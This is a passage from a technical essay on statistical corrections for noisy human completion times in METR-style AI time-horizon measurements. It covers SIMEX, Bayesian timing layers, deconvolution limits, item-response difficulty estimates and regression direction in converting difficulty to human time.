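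Barry's model offers a plausible reason for Moss's very low 80% horizons. Barry thought Moss found so much more variation in difficulty because Moss used one residual for both timed and estimated tasks. Giving estimated tasks their own error term shrinks the residual for the timed tasks and raises the marginal 80% horizon. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) applies Bayesian methods to an index by the research group Epoch AI, but that index has no human times to correct.

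### Korenblit's timing layer

Korenblit added the missing layer to Moss's model after finding that METR's public repository contains the individual human attempts as well as the averages. Having the individual attempts removes the obstacle Moss had described, at least for tasks with two or more successes. Korenblit's comparison of error distributions favoured Student's t, but it concerns only this layer and doesn't show that the full model predicts AI success better than a simpler one.

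Korenblit's results changed little when the assumed standard deviation of an estimate's error rose from 0.8 to 1.25, even though this more than doubles the error variance. A rough calculation shows why. Estimates make up 29% of the suite, so the average noise variance over all tasks rises by only about 0.6 squared doublings. With the worked example's spread of task lengths, this shortens a horizon six doublings above the average by about 12%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any frontier horizon. The calculation assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the suite, and noise concentrated in the longest tasks could have a larger effect.

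Korenblit also used the refit to test whether progress had sped up. When the trend in ability was allowed one bend, the bend fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit then weighted the bent and straight trends to give the best combined predictions, and the bent trend received 64% of the weight. The two fit almost equally well, so Korenblit treats this as a slight preference for the bend. Timing noise that grows with task length is unlikely to have caused a bend this early, because Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, far below the task lengths at which METR relies on guesses.

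### Comparison with SIMEX

If the layers are right and both methods use the same noise variance, they should agree. In the worked example, both bring the 12-hour horizon down to 6.9 hours. The published results look different:

| Analysis | Task suite | 50% horizons | 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry, SIMEX, separate slopes | January 2026 | 36% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change before Opus 4.5 | 9% higher for Opus 4.6 |
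| Barry, SIMEX, common slope | January 2026 | 6% lower for Opus 4.6 | 6% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Barry, Bayesian | Original | Often somewhat higher | About twice as high for leading AIs |

The Bayesian figures use the original suite and stop at Claude Opus 4.5, so they don't cover the AI for which SIMEX makes the biggest difference. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AIs on the January suite, which limits any comparison between the two suites. The Bayesian row also differs from METR's figures in both its model and its selection of tasks, whereas the SIMEX rows change only the noise. The opposite signs at 50% therefore don't show that either method is wrong.

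Korenblit's result is easier to reconcile with SIMEX. Moss's model assigns slopes to tasks instead of AIs, so no AI can have its own shallow curve. SIMEX with a common slope also changes the 50% horizon very little. The 36% reduction appears when Opus 4.6 has its own slope, which the data barely constrain, so noise can distort it. The effect of timing noise at the frontier therefore depends heavily on how the analyst models the slopes.

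To compare the methods properly, an analyst would fit both to the January suite with the same tasks, slopes and noise variances. Adding the failed attempts and the extra baselines to the Bayesian model afterwards would show what those data contribute. SIMEX would remain a simpler check on that model.

### Suites made mostly of estimates

Kinniment and colleagues note in their title that the capabilities METR tracks are "getting harder to measure". When most long tasks in a suite have an estimate but no baseline, as in METR's second suite, a joint model has very little timing data where such data would be most useful. The analyst must then carry over $\sigma_g$ from shorter tasks or choose it by judgment.

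Such a suite also strengthens the feedback. With 1.5 doublings of error in an estimate and offsets of the same size, the AIs' results have a weight of 47% in placing a task on the human-time axis. If estimates of week-long tasks have an error of 2 doublings, a factor of 4, the weight rises to 59%, and the AIs' results would count for more than the human estimate.

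## Deconvolution: recovering the true distribution without assuming its shape

The Bayesian model in the previous section assumes that true times follow a normal distribution on the log scale. METR's suite may not fit that assumption, because it combines 66 very short tasks with longer ones from other collections. Deconvolution estimates the distribution of true times from the recorded ones without assuming a shape for it, but the analyst has to know how the noise is distributed.

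### Undoing the blur

If a suite had many tasks that truly took 4 hours, noise would spread their recorded times into a hump around 4 hours. The distribution of recorded times is the sum of such humps over all true lengths. With $f_X$, $f_U$ and $f_W$ for the densities of true log times, noise and recorded log times,

$$f_W(w) = \int f_X(w-u)\,f_U(u)\,du$$

Mathematicians call this operation convolution. Fourier analysis turns it into multiplication by describing each distribution as a sum of waves of different lengths. The characteristic function $\varphi(t)$ gives the strength of the wave whose crests lie $2\pi/t$ apart, on a scale where no wave can be stronger than 1. The noise multiplies the strength of each wave by a known factor, $\varphi_W(t) = \varphi_X(t)\,\varphi_U(t)$, so the analyst can divide by that factor and add the waves up again:

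$$f_X(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int e^{-itx}\,\frac{\varphi_W(t)}{\varphi_U(t)}\,dt$$

In practice, the analyst has to estimate $\varphi_W$ from a limited number of tasks. Putting that estimate straight into the formula fails because, as the waves get shorter, $\varphi_U$ goes to zero but the estimate of $\varphi_W$ does not, so the ratio grows without limit (Kato and Sasaki, 2017, *Uniform confidence bands for nonparametric errors-in-variables regression*). The standard remedy, the deconvolution kernel estimator, leaves out all waves shorter than a cutoff.

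For normal noise, $\varphi_U(t) = e^{-\sigma_u^2t^2/2}$. With the worked example's noise of 1.5 doublings and METR's 228 tasks, the sampling error in each wave's strength is about $1/\sqrt{228}$ = 0.07 before the division. Afterwards it looks like this:

| Distance between crests | Share of the wave that survives the noise | Sampling error after the division |
|---|---|---|
| 16 doublings | 84% | 0.08 |
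| 8 doublings | 50% | 0.13 |
| 4 doublings | 6% | 1.1 |
| 3 doublings | 0.7% | 9 |
| 2 doublings | 0.0015% | 4,400 |

No true wave can be stronger than 1, so the estimates for waves of 4 doublings (a factor of 16 in time) or less are useless. Deconvolution therefore can't show whether a suite has separate clusters of 2-hour and 8-hour tasks, which are only 2 doublings apart.

### Why more tasks hardly help

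Setting the sampling error after the division equal to 1 gives the shortest wave that $n$ tasks could reveal at best:

$$\text{shortest wave} = \frac{2\pi\,\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

The shortest wave is 4.0 doublings long for 228 tasks and still 3.0 for 22,800. Halving it to 2.0 would take 228⁴ tasks, or about 2.7 billion. Halving the noise would also halve it, because the shortest wave is proportional to $\sigma_u$.

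No estimator can avoid this limit. Carroll and Hall proved in 1988 that with normal noise the error of any estimator shrinks no faster than a negative power of $\ln n$. Fan extended the result to other kinds of noise in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem* (1988) by comparing two distributions that differ by one narrow bump. The noise blurs the bump so much that $n$ recorded values can't show which distribution produced them, so any estimator must be wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of the two.

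In Fan's 1991 summary, the smoother the noise distribution, the harder the problem. The double exponential distribution has a sharp peak and so preserves more fine detail than the normal. If the true density has two bounded derivatives, the best possible errors shrink as follows:

| Noise | Error proportional to | Reduction from 100 times as many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $n^{-2/5}$ | factor of 6.3 |
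| Double exponential | $n^{-2/9}$ | factor of 2.8 |
| Normal | $1/\ln n$ | factor of 1.8 |

Student's t, which Korenblit found to fit METR's baselines best, is also so smooth that the rate is logarithmic. Estimating a share, such as the fraction of tasks that truly take more than 8 hours, is somewhat easier than estimating the density at one length, but Fan showed that the rate is still logarithmic.

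These rates describe the worst case. Butucea and Tsybakov (2004), in *Sharp optimality for density deconvolution with dominating bias*, call the usual pessimism about normal noise exaggerated, because real distributions are often much smoother than the least favourable ones. They proved that for very smooth distributions, the error can shrink faster than any power of $\ln n$. In the worked example, the true times have a standard deviation of 4 doublings, so their wave of 8 doublings has a strength of only 0.7%, and leaving out the shorter waves loses almost nothing. The estimate is then good, but a normal curve would have been just as good. If the suite has clusters and gaps, the cutoff removes them from the estimate.

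### Efron's smoother alternative

Efron (2016), in *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates*, accepts some bias in return for stability. Efron describes the logarithm of the true density by a smooth curve with a few adjustable coefficients $\alpha$, and chooses the coefficients that make the recorded times most probable. On a grid of possible true log times $x_j$,

$$g_j(\alpha) \propto e^{Q(x_j)\cdot\alpha}, \qquad \text{maximise } \sum_i \ln \sum_j g_j(\alpha)\,p(w_i \mid x_j)$$

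Here $g_j$ is the share of tasks at $x_j$, $Q$ contains the building blocks of the smooth curve, and $p(w_i \mid x_j)$ is the probability of recording $w_i$ when the true value is $x_j$. The noise level can differ between tasks, so the same formula works for a guess and for an average of four baselines. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) uses this method with a five-degree-of-freedom spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

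An example with 124 tasks shows the difference from direct inversion. A faulty stopwatch records the correct time with probability 1/2, half the correct time with probability 1/4, and double the correct time with probability 1/4. The true lengths run from 1 hour to 16 hours, so the recorded lengths run from 30 minutes to 32 hours. The expected number of tasks at each recorded length, from shortest to longest, is 16, 40, 36, 18, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose the actual counts, by chance, are 14, 44, 34, 20, 6, 5 and 1.

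The true counts can be recovered directly, starting from the shortest recorded length. Only true 1-hour tasks can be recorded at 30 minutes, and a quarter of them are, so the 14 tasks recorded at 30 minutes imply 56 true 1-hour tasks. Half of those, 28, are recorded at 1 hour. The other 16 of the 44 tasks recorded at 1 hour must be a quarter of the true 2-hour tasks, which implies 64 of them. The same steps give the counts for the remaining lengths.

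For the smooth fit, assume that the number of tasks changes by the same factor with each doubling. The most probable factor is 0.49.

| True length | Actual number of tasks | Direct inversion | Smooth fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 | 56 | 65 |
| 2 hours | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 hours | 16 | −48 | 16 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 112 | 8 |
| 16 hours | 4 | −152 | 4 |

None of the recorded counts is off by more than four tasks, but direct inversion turns these small errors into an error of 156 in the number of 16-hour tasks. The smooth fit does so well partly because it assumes the kind of pattern the actual numbers follow, halving with each doubling of task length. It would miss a second cluster at 16 hours. Efron's spline could show a broad second cluster but not a narrow one. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* describes the spline's estimates as practical but biased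 when the true distribution lies outside the assumed family.

*Bayesian deconvolution* (Koenker, 2017) compared Efron's method with Fourier kernels and with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator, which maximises the same likelihood without restricting the distribution's shape. With normal noise, both likelihood methods did better than the Fourier kernels. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimate puts all the tasks at a few exact lengths, but after smoothing it was competitive with Efron's when the true distribution was smooth.

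Another way to stabilise the estimate is to assume that the true distribution has a single peak, as *False discovery rates* does for the distribution of effects in studies that test many hypotheses at once. That assumption is risky for a suite assembled from several collections.

The fitted distribution also shows how far to shrink each recorded time. In the stopwatch suite, the true times of tasks recorded at 4 hours have a geometric mean of 3.2 hours, and those of tasks recorded at 16 hours have a geometric mean of 11 hours. When the noise is normal, Tweedie's formula gives the same kind of average directly from the density of recorded times, so an analyst who only wants to calibrate the times can skip deconvolution, which is unstable.

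### From the distribution of tasks to the success curve

Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables*, extended deconvolution from distributions to curves. For an AI, the method amounts to deconvolving the solved tasks and all tasks separately, and then dividing one by the other:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K_h(x - w_i)}{\sum_i K_h(x - w_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the AI's success rate on task $i$ and $K_h$ is the deconvolution kernel, which spreads each task over nearby lengths in a way that undoes the blur on average. The bandwidth $h$ sets the cutoff for short waves.

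Suppose an AI solves half of the 4-hour tasks in the stopwatch suite, a quarter of the 8-hour tasks and none of the 16-hour tasks. On average, nine tasks have a recorded time of 8 hours: four that truly take 4 hours, four that take 8 and one that takes 16. The AI solves two of the 4-hour tasks and one of the 8-hour tasks, so its success rate at a recorded 8 hours is 33%, although the true rate is 25%. Deconvolution removes the 4-hour and 16-hour tasks from both the numerator and the denominator. This works only if the stopwatch errors follow the same pattern on solved and unsolved tasks.

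Fan and Truong proved that no other method can converge faster than these kernel estimators, whose rates are again logarithmic when the noise is normal. The kernel also takes negative values at some distances, so the estimated success rate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The estimate is least stable where tasks are scarce and the denominator is close to zero, which is where the 50% horizon lies for frontier AIs in METR's suite.

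METR's noise differs from task to task, but Fan and Truong's estimator assumes the same noise distribution for every observation. *Nonparametric Regression Estimation in the Heteroscedastic Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Delaigle and Meister, 2007) adapts the estimator to unequal noise. Confidence bands are harder to get. Kato and Sasaki derived bands that cover the whole curve at once, but their proof excludes normal noise because its density is too smooth.

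### Success rates from repeated runs

Researchers in AI evaluation have used a related method on the vertical axis. An AI has some true success rate $p$ on each task, but an evaluator sees only how many of $n$ runs succeed. If $G$ is the distribution of true rates over tasks, the chance of seeing $s$ successes is

$$P(s) = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\,dG(p)$$

Recovering $G$ from the counts is also a deconvolution, with binomial noise in place of timing error.

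Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used such a distribution to explain why, when an AI has $k$ tries at each problem and needs only one success, the share of problems left unsolved often falls as a power of $k$. On a single problem with success rate $p$, however, the chance of failing every time is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall more slowly because the problems still unsolved after many tries are mostly those with very low success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance of $k$ failures is $1/(k+1)$, a power law.

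Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution of success rates for the Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems. They assumed a distribution with three adjustable parameters, so the fit still depended on an assumed shape. Repeated runs can't distinguish between success rates below about 1 divided by the number of runs. For example, a problem that the AI solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of showing no success in 100. The fit therefore used only the total share of problems in that lowest range. On simulated data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual straight-line fit.

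Without assuming a shape, we can learn little about $G$ from a few runs per task. Zhao shows that $n$ runs per task determine only the first $n$ moments of $G$, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$. METR's six runs give six averages, and many different distributions share them.

Zhao also describes an anonymous 2026 conference submission that fits a distribution without an assumed shape to METR's repeated runs. The submission asks whether an AI's risk of failure per minute of human time rises or falls as a task goes on. It models the success rate on task $i$ as

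$$p_i = \exp\!\big(-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^k\big)$$

where the frailty $Z_i$ makes some tasks riskier than others, $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ above 1 means that the risk rises. Earlier analysts had concluded from fitted success curves that the risk falls. But risky tasks tend to fail early, so a mixture of tasks can show a falling risk even if it is constant within each task. After estimating the distribution of $Z$ from the repeated runs, the submission found values of $k$ above 1.

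Zhao's tests of the method give reason to doubt the size of that estimate. On simulated data, the method overestimated $k$, and its intervals missed the true value in two of four runs. On an arithmetic task with checkable steps, it estimated $k$ at 7.45 using only the final results of tasks of different lengths, but at 4.20 using the steps within runs of the longest task.

Even without assuming a shape for $Z$, the method still assumes that a task's early steps are no harder when the task is longer. Zhao found that this was false for the arithmetic task. In a pilot, the AI got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task went on to step 48.

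These fits all treat the human times as exact. Binomial noise is much easier to handle than timing noise. Its distribution follows from the number of runs, and an evaluator can reduce it by running the AI again. To handle timing noise, the evaluator has to estimate its variance from repeated human baselines.

### When to deconvolve the horizontal axis

Barry, Korenblit and Zhao corrected METR's recorded times using SIMEX or parametric models, so a worked example of deconvolving the horizontal axis has to come from health economics. Kato and Sasaki estimated how medical costs vary with body mass index (BMI), which people misreport. They combined two US surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, to estimate the distribution of the reporting errors instead of assuming a formula for it. AI evaluators could build a similar sample of errors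 from tasks that have both an expert's estimate and several baselines, though they would first have to remove the noise in the baselines.

The errors need to be well known, because deconvolution magnifies mistakes about them. If an analyst uses Korenblit's figure of 1.25 for the noise in an estimated time when Barry's 1.05 is right, waves in the distribution that repeat every 4 doublings come out more than three times too strong, and the recovered distribution shows clusters and gaps that don't exist.

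For estimating a single 50% horizon from a suite of METR's size, a parametric correction is the better choice. Deconvolution becomes worthwhile when an evaluator wants to know the shape of the curve, and the budget is then better spent on repeated baselines than on more tasks. With one baseline each, 10,000 tasks could reveal waves of 2.3 doublings at best. Four baselines on each of 228 tasks could reveal waves of 1.5 doublings, with less than a tenth as many baselines.

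One candidate is the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes where Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty hardly rises with human time. It is about 4 doublings wide, and METR has timed people on most tasks of that length. If every task in the suite had the 0.8 doublings of noise that two baselines give, the shortest wave that deconvolution could recover would be 2.2 doublings long. That resolution might be enough to test whether the stretch is really flat, but not to locate its ends precisely.

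## When difficulty is estimated from the AI results themselves

A difficulty axis built with item response theory has no timing noise because it doesn't use human completion times. Task positions on the axis still have errors, but these behave differently from timing noise because analysts often use the same AI results to place tasks on the axis and to plot performance against it.

### How well AI results fix a task's difficulty

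If the AIs' abilities are known and each AI attempts task $i$ once, the standard error of its difficulty in the one-parameter model is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat b_i) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is AI $j$'s chance of success. An AI with a 50% chance adds 0.25 to the sum, and an AI with a 5% chance adds only 0.05. Eight AIs that each have a 50% chance therefore give a standard error of 0.71 units. With METR's curve and a slope of 0.8, one unit of difficulty is worth a factor of 3.5 in human time, so 0.71 units is a factor of 2.4. That is slightly less precise than timing one person. If each of the eight AIs has a 5% chance, the standard error is a factor of almost 8.

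The formula treats the AIs as independent, but AIs trained on similar data tend to fail on the same tasks. If their results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, eight AIs provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide no more than 2. Results from many similar AIs give a precise estimate only of the task's difficulty for AIs of that kind. For example, if every AI in the data reads charts badly, a task that depends on reading a chart will look hard, and its estimated difficulty will be too high for the first AI that reads charts well.

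A task that no AI solves has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, because the probability that every AI fails keeps rising as the assumed difficulty rises. A prior makes the estimate finite, but then mostly determines its value. Suppose eight AIs each have a 50% horizon of one hour and all fail the task. The table shows the task's most probable difficulty under three normal priors, each centred on the difficulty of a one-hour task.

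| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.5 units | 6 hours |
| 2 units | 2.5 units | 22 hours |
| 3 units | 3.1 units | 48 hours |

A prior also pulls the difficulty estimates for the other tasks toward the average, which changes the kind of error that remains. Maximum-likelihood estimates scatter around the true difficulties, so their error is close to classical. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 units and the standard error is 0.71, these estimates have a standard deviation of 2.1. Posterior means from a model with the right prior have a standard deviation of only 1.9, and the true difficulties scatter around them, which is Berkson error. Running SIMEX on difficulties that a prior has already shrunk therefore corrects them twice.

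### The same results on both axes

All of this holds only for an AI whose results did not help to set the difficulties. Otherwise, the same luck affects both the AI's result on a task and the task's estimated difficulty. With eight AIs at a 50% pass rate, one lucky pass lowers a task's estimated difficulty by about 0.5 units, nearly a factor of 2 in human time, and also counts as a success at that lower difficulty. This differential error makes the curve too steep.

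Suppose eight equally able AIs each attempt 500 tasks once. The tasks fall into five groups of 100, and every AI's true success rate is 5% on the first group, 20% on the second, 50% on the third, 80% on the fourth and 95% on the fifth. The analyst sorts the tasks by how many AIs solved them, and then all eight AIs attempt every task again.

| AIs that solved the task in the first round | Expected number of tasks | Success rate, first round | Success rate, second round |
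|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 84 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 of 8 | 65 | 12.5% | 15% |
| 4 of 8 | 37 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 of 8 | 65 | 87.5% | 85% |
| 8 of 8 | 84 | 100% | 92% |

The 84 unsolved tasks consist of 66 with a true rate of 5%, 17 with a rate of 20% and, on average, less than one with a rate of 50%. The AIs solve 8% of them on the rerun without having improved. An evaluator who builds a "hard" benchmark from tasks that current AIs failed should therefore expect the next AI to score about 8% even if it is no better than the current ones. If the evaluator also records the current AIs' scores as 0%, the benchmark will look harder and the next AI more capable than they are.

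Leaving out the unsolved tasks creates the opposite problem by making the hardest remaining tasks look too easy. Of the 100 tasks with a true success rate of 5%, only 34 have a success in the first round, and the observed success rate averages 15% on those 34.

The remedy is to estimate difficulty from one set of results and draw the curve from another. METR has six runs of each AI on each task, so an analyst could estimate the difficulties from three and plot the other three. This prevents luck in any one run from affecting both the difficulties and the curve, but an AI that is unusually good at one task will be good at it in both halves. It is safer to estimate the difficulties from other AIs' results and use the AI's own results only for its curve. The analyst should also leave the developer's other AIs out of the difficulty estimates, since they probably share its unusual strengths and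 weaknesses.

Once the results are separate, the ordinary flattening returns because the difficulties are still noisy. The analyst can measure this noise without new data by splitting the AIs into two groups and estimating each task's difficulty from each group. Half the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the noise variance of one estimate, just as with repeated baselines, but it does not include the effect of peculiarities that both groups share.

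### Turning difficulty into human time

A difficulty of 2.5 units has no practical meaning by itself, so analysts anchor the scale by fitting a line between difficulty and log human time on tasks that have both. They can fit this line in two ways, which give different answers.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter IRT model to results from several benchmarks at once, with 51% of the AI–task pairs observed. It then regressed log human time on difficulty, using METR's original 170 tasks as the anchor. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, or 1.18 doublings.

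Regressing difficulty on log time and then inverting the line gives a steeper conversion. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to $R^2$, so difficulty rises by 0.81/1.18 = 0.69 units per doubling of time. Inverting this slope gives 1.45 doublings per unit of difficulty, so each unit multiplies time by 2.74. Both lines pass through the average task, and the gap between them grows with distance from it. If the average task takes 8 minutes, an AI with an ability 4 units above its difficulty has a horizon of 3.5 hours by the regression of log time on difficulty and 7.5 hours by the inverted line.

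The direction of the regression depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. To predict how long people would need for one task of known difficulty, the analyst should regress log time on difficulty, because that line gives the average log time of tasks at each difficulty. A time horizon is the length at which tasks are, on average, just hard enough that the AI succeeds half the time. Estimating it requires the average difficulty at each length, so the analyst should regress difficulty on log time and invert the fitted line.

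Liu and colleagues used their line for both purposes. They took the AI with the highest estimated ability in each two-month window of releases and converted that ability into human time. The resulting 50% horizon doubles about every 6 months. With the inverted line, the same abilities give a doubling time of 4.9 months.

Timing noise complicates this advice, because it flattens the regression of difficulty on recorded time, and inverting a line that is too flat stretches the horizons. Difficulty offsets have the opposite effect on the other regression. In the worked example, with 1.5 doublings of each, the true answer lies between the two lines:

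| Conversion | 50% horizon of the frontier AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded time on difficulty | 4.2 h | 4.6 months |
| True relation | 6.9 h | 4.0 months |
| Difficulty on recorded time, inverted | 12 h | 3.5 months |

An analyst who knows the reliability ratio $r$ of the recorded times can multiply the inverted slope by it. If $r$ is 0.95 for Liu and colleagues' tasks, the conversion becomes 1.38 doublings per unit and their doubling time becomes 5.1 months. Most of the gap between the two lines then comes from the direction of the regression rather than timing noise.

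### What BRIDGE adds to METR's trend

The trend that Liu and colleagues report is only partly independent of METR's seven-month doubling time, although they describe it as independent validation. They anchor their scale to METR's tasks and human times, so a systematic error in those times that changes with task length would affect both trends. The new evidence is that AI results on other benchmarks give a similar rate when placed on the same scale.

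Taking the best AI in each window adds a small upward bias, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. This bias affects the trend only if the noise or the number of AIs per window changes over time.

To test the predicted human times, they applied the line to four benchmarks they had not used to fit it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug fixes in four time categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. From MLE-bench, they used 38 machine-learning competitions. GDPval has professional work from 44 occupations, and Cybench has security challenges with the time the first human team needed. They report that the predictions agree well with the available human times and with expectations.

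If METR's recorded times have a standard deviation of 4.3 doublings, as in the worked example, an $R^2$ of 0.81 leaves predictions for single tasks with an error of roughly 1.9 doublings, a factor of 3.6. The middle categories of SWE-bench each span a factor of 4, so errors of that size would put more than half of the tasks from a middle category into the wrong one. Averages over many tasks would be much more accurate, unless the new benchmark differs from METR's suite as a whole. SWE-bench probably does differ, because its categories are based on times for engineers who already know the code, while METR's times are for people who don't.

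The regression of log time on difficulty also pulls every prediction toward METR's average length, because among METR's tasks of a given difficulty, short ones that are unusually hard for AIs outnumber long ones that are unusually easy. If nearly all of a benchmark's tasks are unusually long, it has few such short tasks, so the regression underestimates how long its tasks take.

Several steps in preparing the data also affect the difficulties:

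- Liu and colleagues count an AI as solving a METR task if it succeeds in at least half of its runs. With six runs, an AI with a true success rate of 80% passes this test 98% of the time, so the fitted curves are steeper than METR's and the 80% horizons are not comparable.
- Each MLE-bench competition counts as three tasks: a valid submission, a score above the median, and a medal. One good submission passes all three, so the model treats one piece of luck as three successes.
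- An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scores GDPval. Work that the judge wrongly rejects looks too difficult.
- They drop the Cybench tasks that no AI solved, on the ground that their difficulties would be unreliable. The hardest remaining tasks then look too easy, so their predicted times are too short.

They also argue that the relation between difficulty and log time should be a straight line, because ability rises steadily while horizons grow exponentially. But a steady exponential trend in horizons is one of the things they set out to find, so the argument assumes part of the result, and the straightness of the line still has to be checked against the data.

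### A curve in place of the line

Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) let the data choose the shape. They took the results of 26 AIs on METR's January suite and replaced log time in the success curve with a flexible function $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and all AIs share $\beta$ and $f$. The function $f$ is a monotone spline, a curve of smoothly joined pieces that never falls. METR had also tried a separate spline for each AI, but these predicted no better than a logistic curve. A shared spline uses the results of all 26 AIs to estimate one shape.

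Their second model gives each task its own latent difficulty, scattered around $f$. They compute the average success rate at each human time, and the horizon is the time at which that average reaches 50%. A time horizon requires working in this direction, from human time to success rate.

In both models, the flat stretch runs from 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian judge the curve by its predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness is how well human time predicts difficulty, and it is high over the whole suite but low within the flat stretch. Comparability means that equal ratios of horizon represent equal gains. The flat stretch breaks comparability, since an AI with a 15-minute horizon has only slightly higher success rates than one with a 4-minute horizon, at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

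To check that the curve was not just fitting chance patterns, they split the task families into five groups and predicted each group using models fitted to the other four. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two are standard measures of how close predicted probabilities come to the outcomes. The other two measure the accuracy of the horizons themselves. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. At a length where the true success rate is $p$, the average penalty is $0.8(1-p)$ if the horizon is above that length and $0.2p$ if it is below. The first is smaller exactly when $p$ exceeds 80%, so the true horizon has the lowest expected penalty.

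Both models scored better on average than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AIs the difference could be due to chance, so the evidence comes from the pooled results. For the strongest AIs, the curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore changes how one should interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes today's frontier horizons.

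Horizons inside the stretch are also very uncertain. Where $f$ rises at a tenth of its usual rate, an error in ability that would move the horizon by 0.3 doublings elsewhere moves it by 3 doublings, a factor of 8. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability $\alpha_j$ instead when horizons are hard to interpret. After rescaling, their ability estimates match the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996, closer than their own horizon estimates do, so METR's chart is very nearly a chart of ability with an axis labelled in hours. An AI's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so errors in the times of a few tasks hardly change it.

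Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against human time understates the scatter. Each task's position combines the AIs' results with the model's prediction for a task of that length, so a task that few AIs solve sits closer to the curve than its results alone would put it. Nguyen and Fithian also tried fitting difficulties without human times and drawing the curve afterwards, which predicted almost as well. That version is a fairer test of whether human time predicts difficulty, because the times don't affect the difficulty estimates.

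### Could timing noise have made the flat stretch?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, although experts guessed many of them. If the times are noisy, the fitted curve shows $E[f(x) \mid w]$, the average of the true curve over the actual lengths that a task recorded at $w$ might have.

Suppose the true curve is perfectly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and rises by one unit per doubling outside that range, and that tasks are equally common at every length. Noise then mixes tasks from the rising parts into both ends of the flat part:

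| Timing noise | Slope in the middle of the stretch | Rise from 2 to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 doublings (two baselines) | 0.01 | 0.6 units |
| 1.5 doublings (estimate) | 0.19 | 1.2 units |

This kind of blurring makes a flat stretch look *less* flat, so the relation Nguyen and Fithian found is probably at least as flat in true time as in recorded time.

Noise can flatten a sloping curve only where many tasks have nearly the same true length. For 0.8 doublings of noise to cut the slope to a fifth, the true times in the stretch would need a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, which would put about two thirds of the tasks within a factor of 1.3 of their average. The recorded spread from 2 to 30 minutes would then be mostly error, which is hard to believe of tasks from so many different families. The spline is a likelier source of distortion. It can't fall, so it would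 also be level over a stretch where longer tasks are actually easier for AIs.

The flat stretch may help separate timing errors from difficulty offsets, which a single recorded time per task cannot do. Where the curve slopes, a task with the wrong time has the wrong expected difficulty, so timing errors add to the scatter around the curve, but on the flat stretch the scatter comes from offsets alone. If offsets vary equally at all lengths, the extra scatter elsewhere measures the timing noise. Nguyen and Fithian's second model already estimates the scatter at each length, but nobody has shown that offsets are equally variable, so this method could check the noise figures from repeated baselines but not replace them.

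Longer tasks are more vulnerable to this error. METR guesses the times for most tasks above eight hours, and the reliability ratio among those tasks could be about 0.5, as in the earlier example. A straight relation would then appear to bend to half its slope. If those tasks average 16 hours, an AI with a true horizon of 32 hours would get an estimated horizon of 64 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again as evaluators add longer tasks. They say their plots would reveal such a change, but the plots can't show whether a new bend comes from the tasks or from the guesses.

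### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some indices do without human time altogether. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each AI, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It places the benchmarks relative to one another through AIs that have taken several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of AI $m$ on benchmark $b$:

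$$\mu_{m,b} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the AI's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A whole benchmark now plays the part of a single task. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, an AI needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

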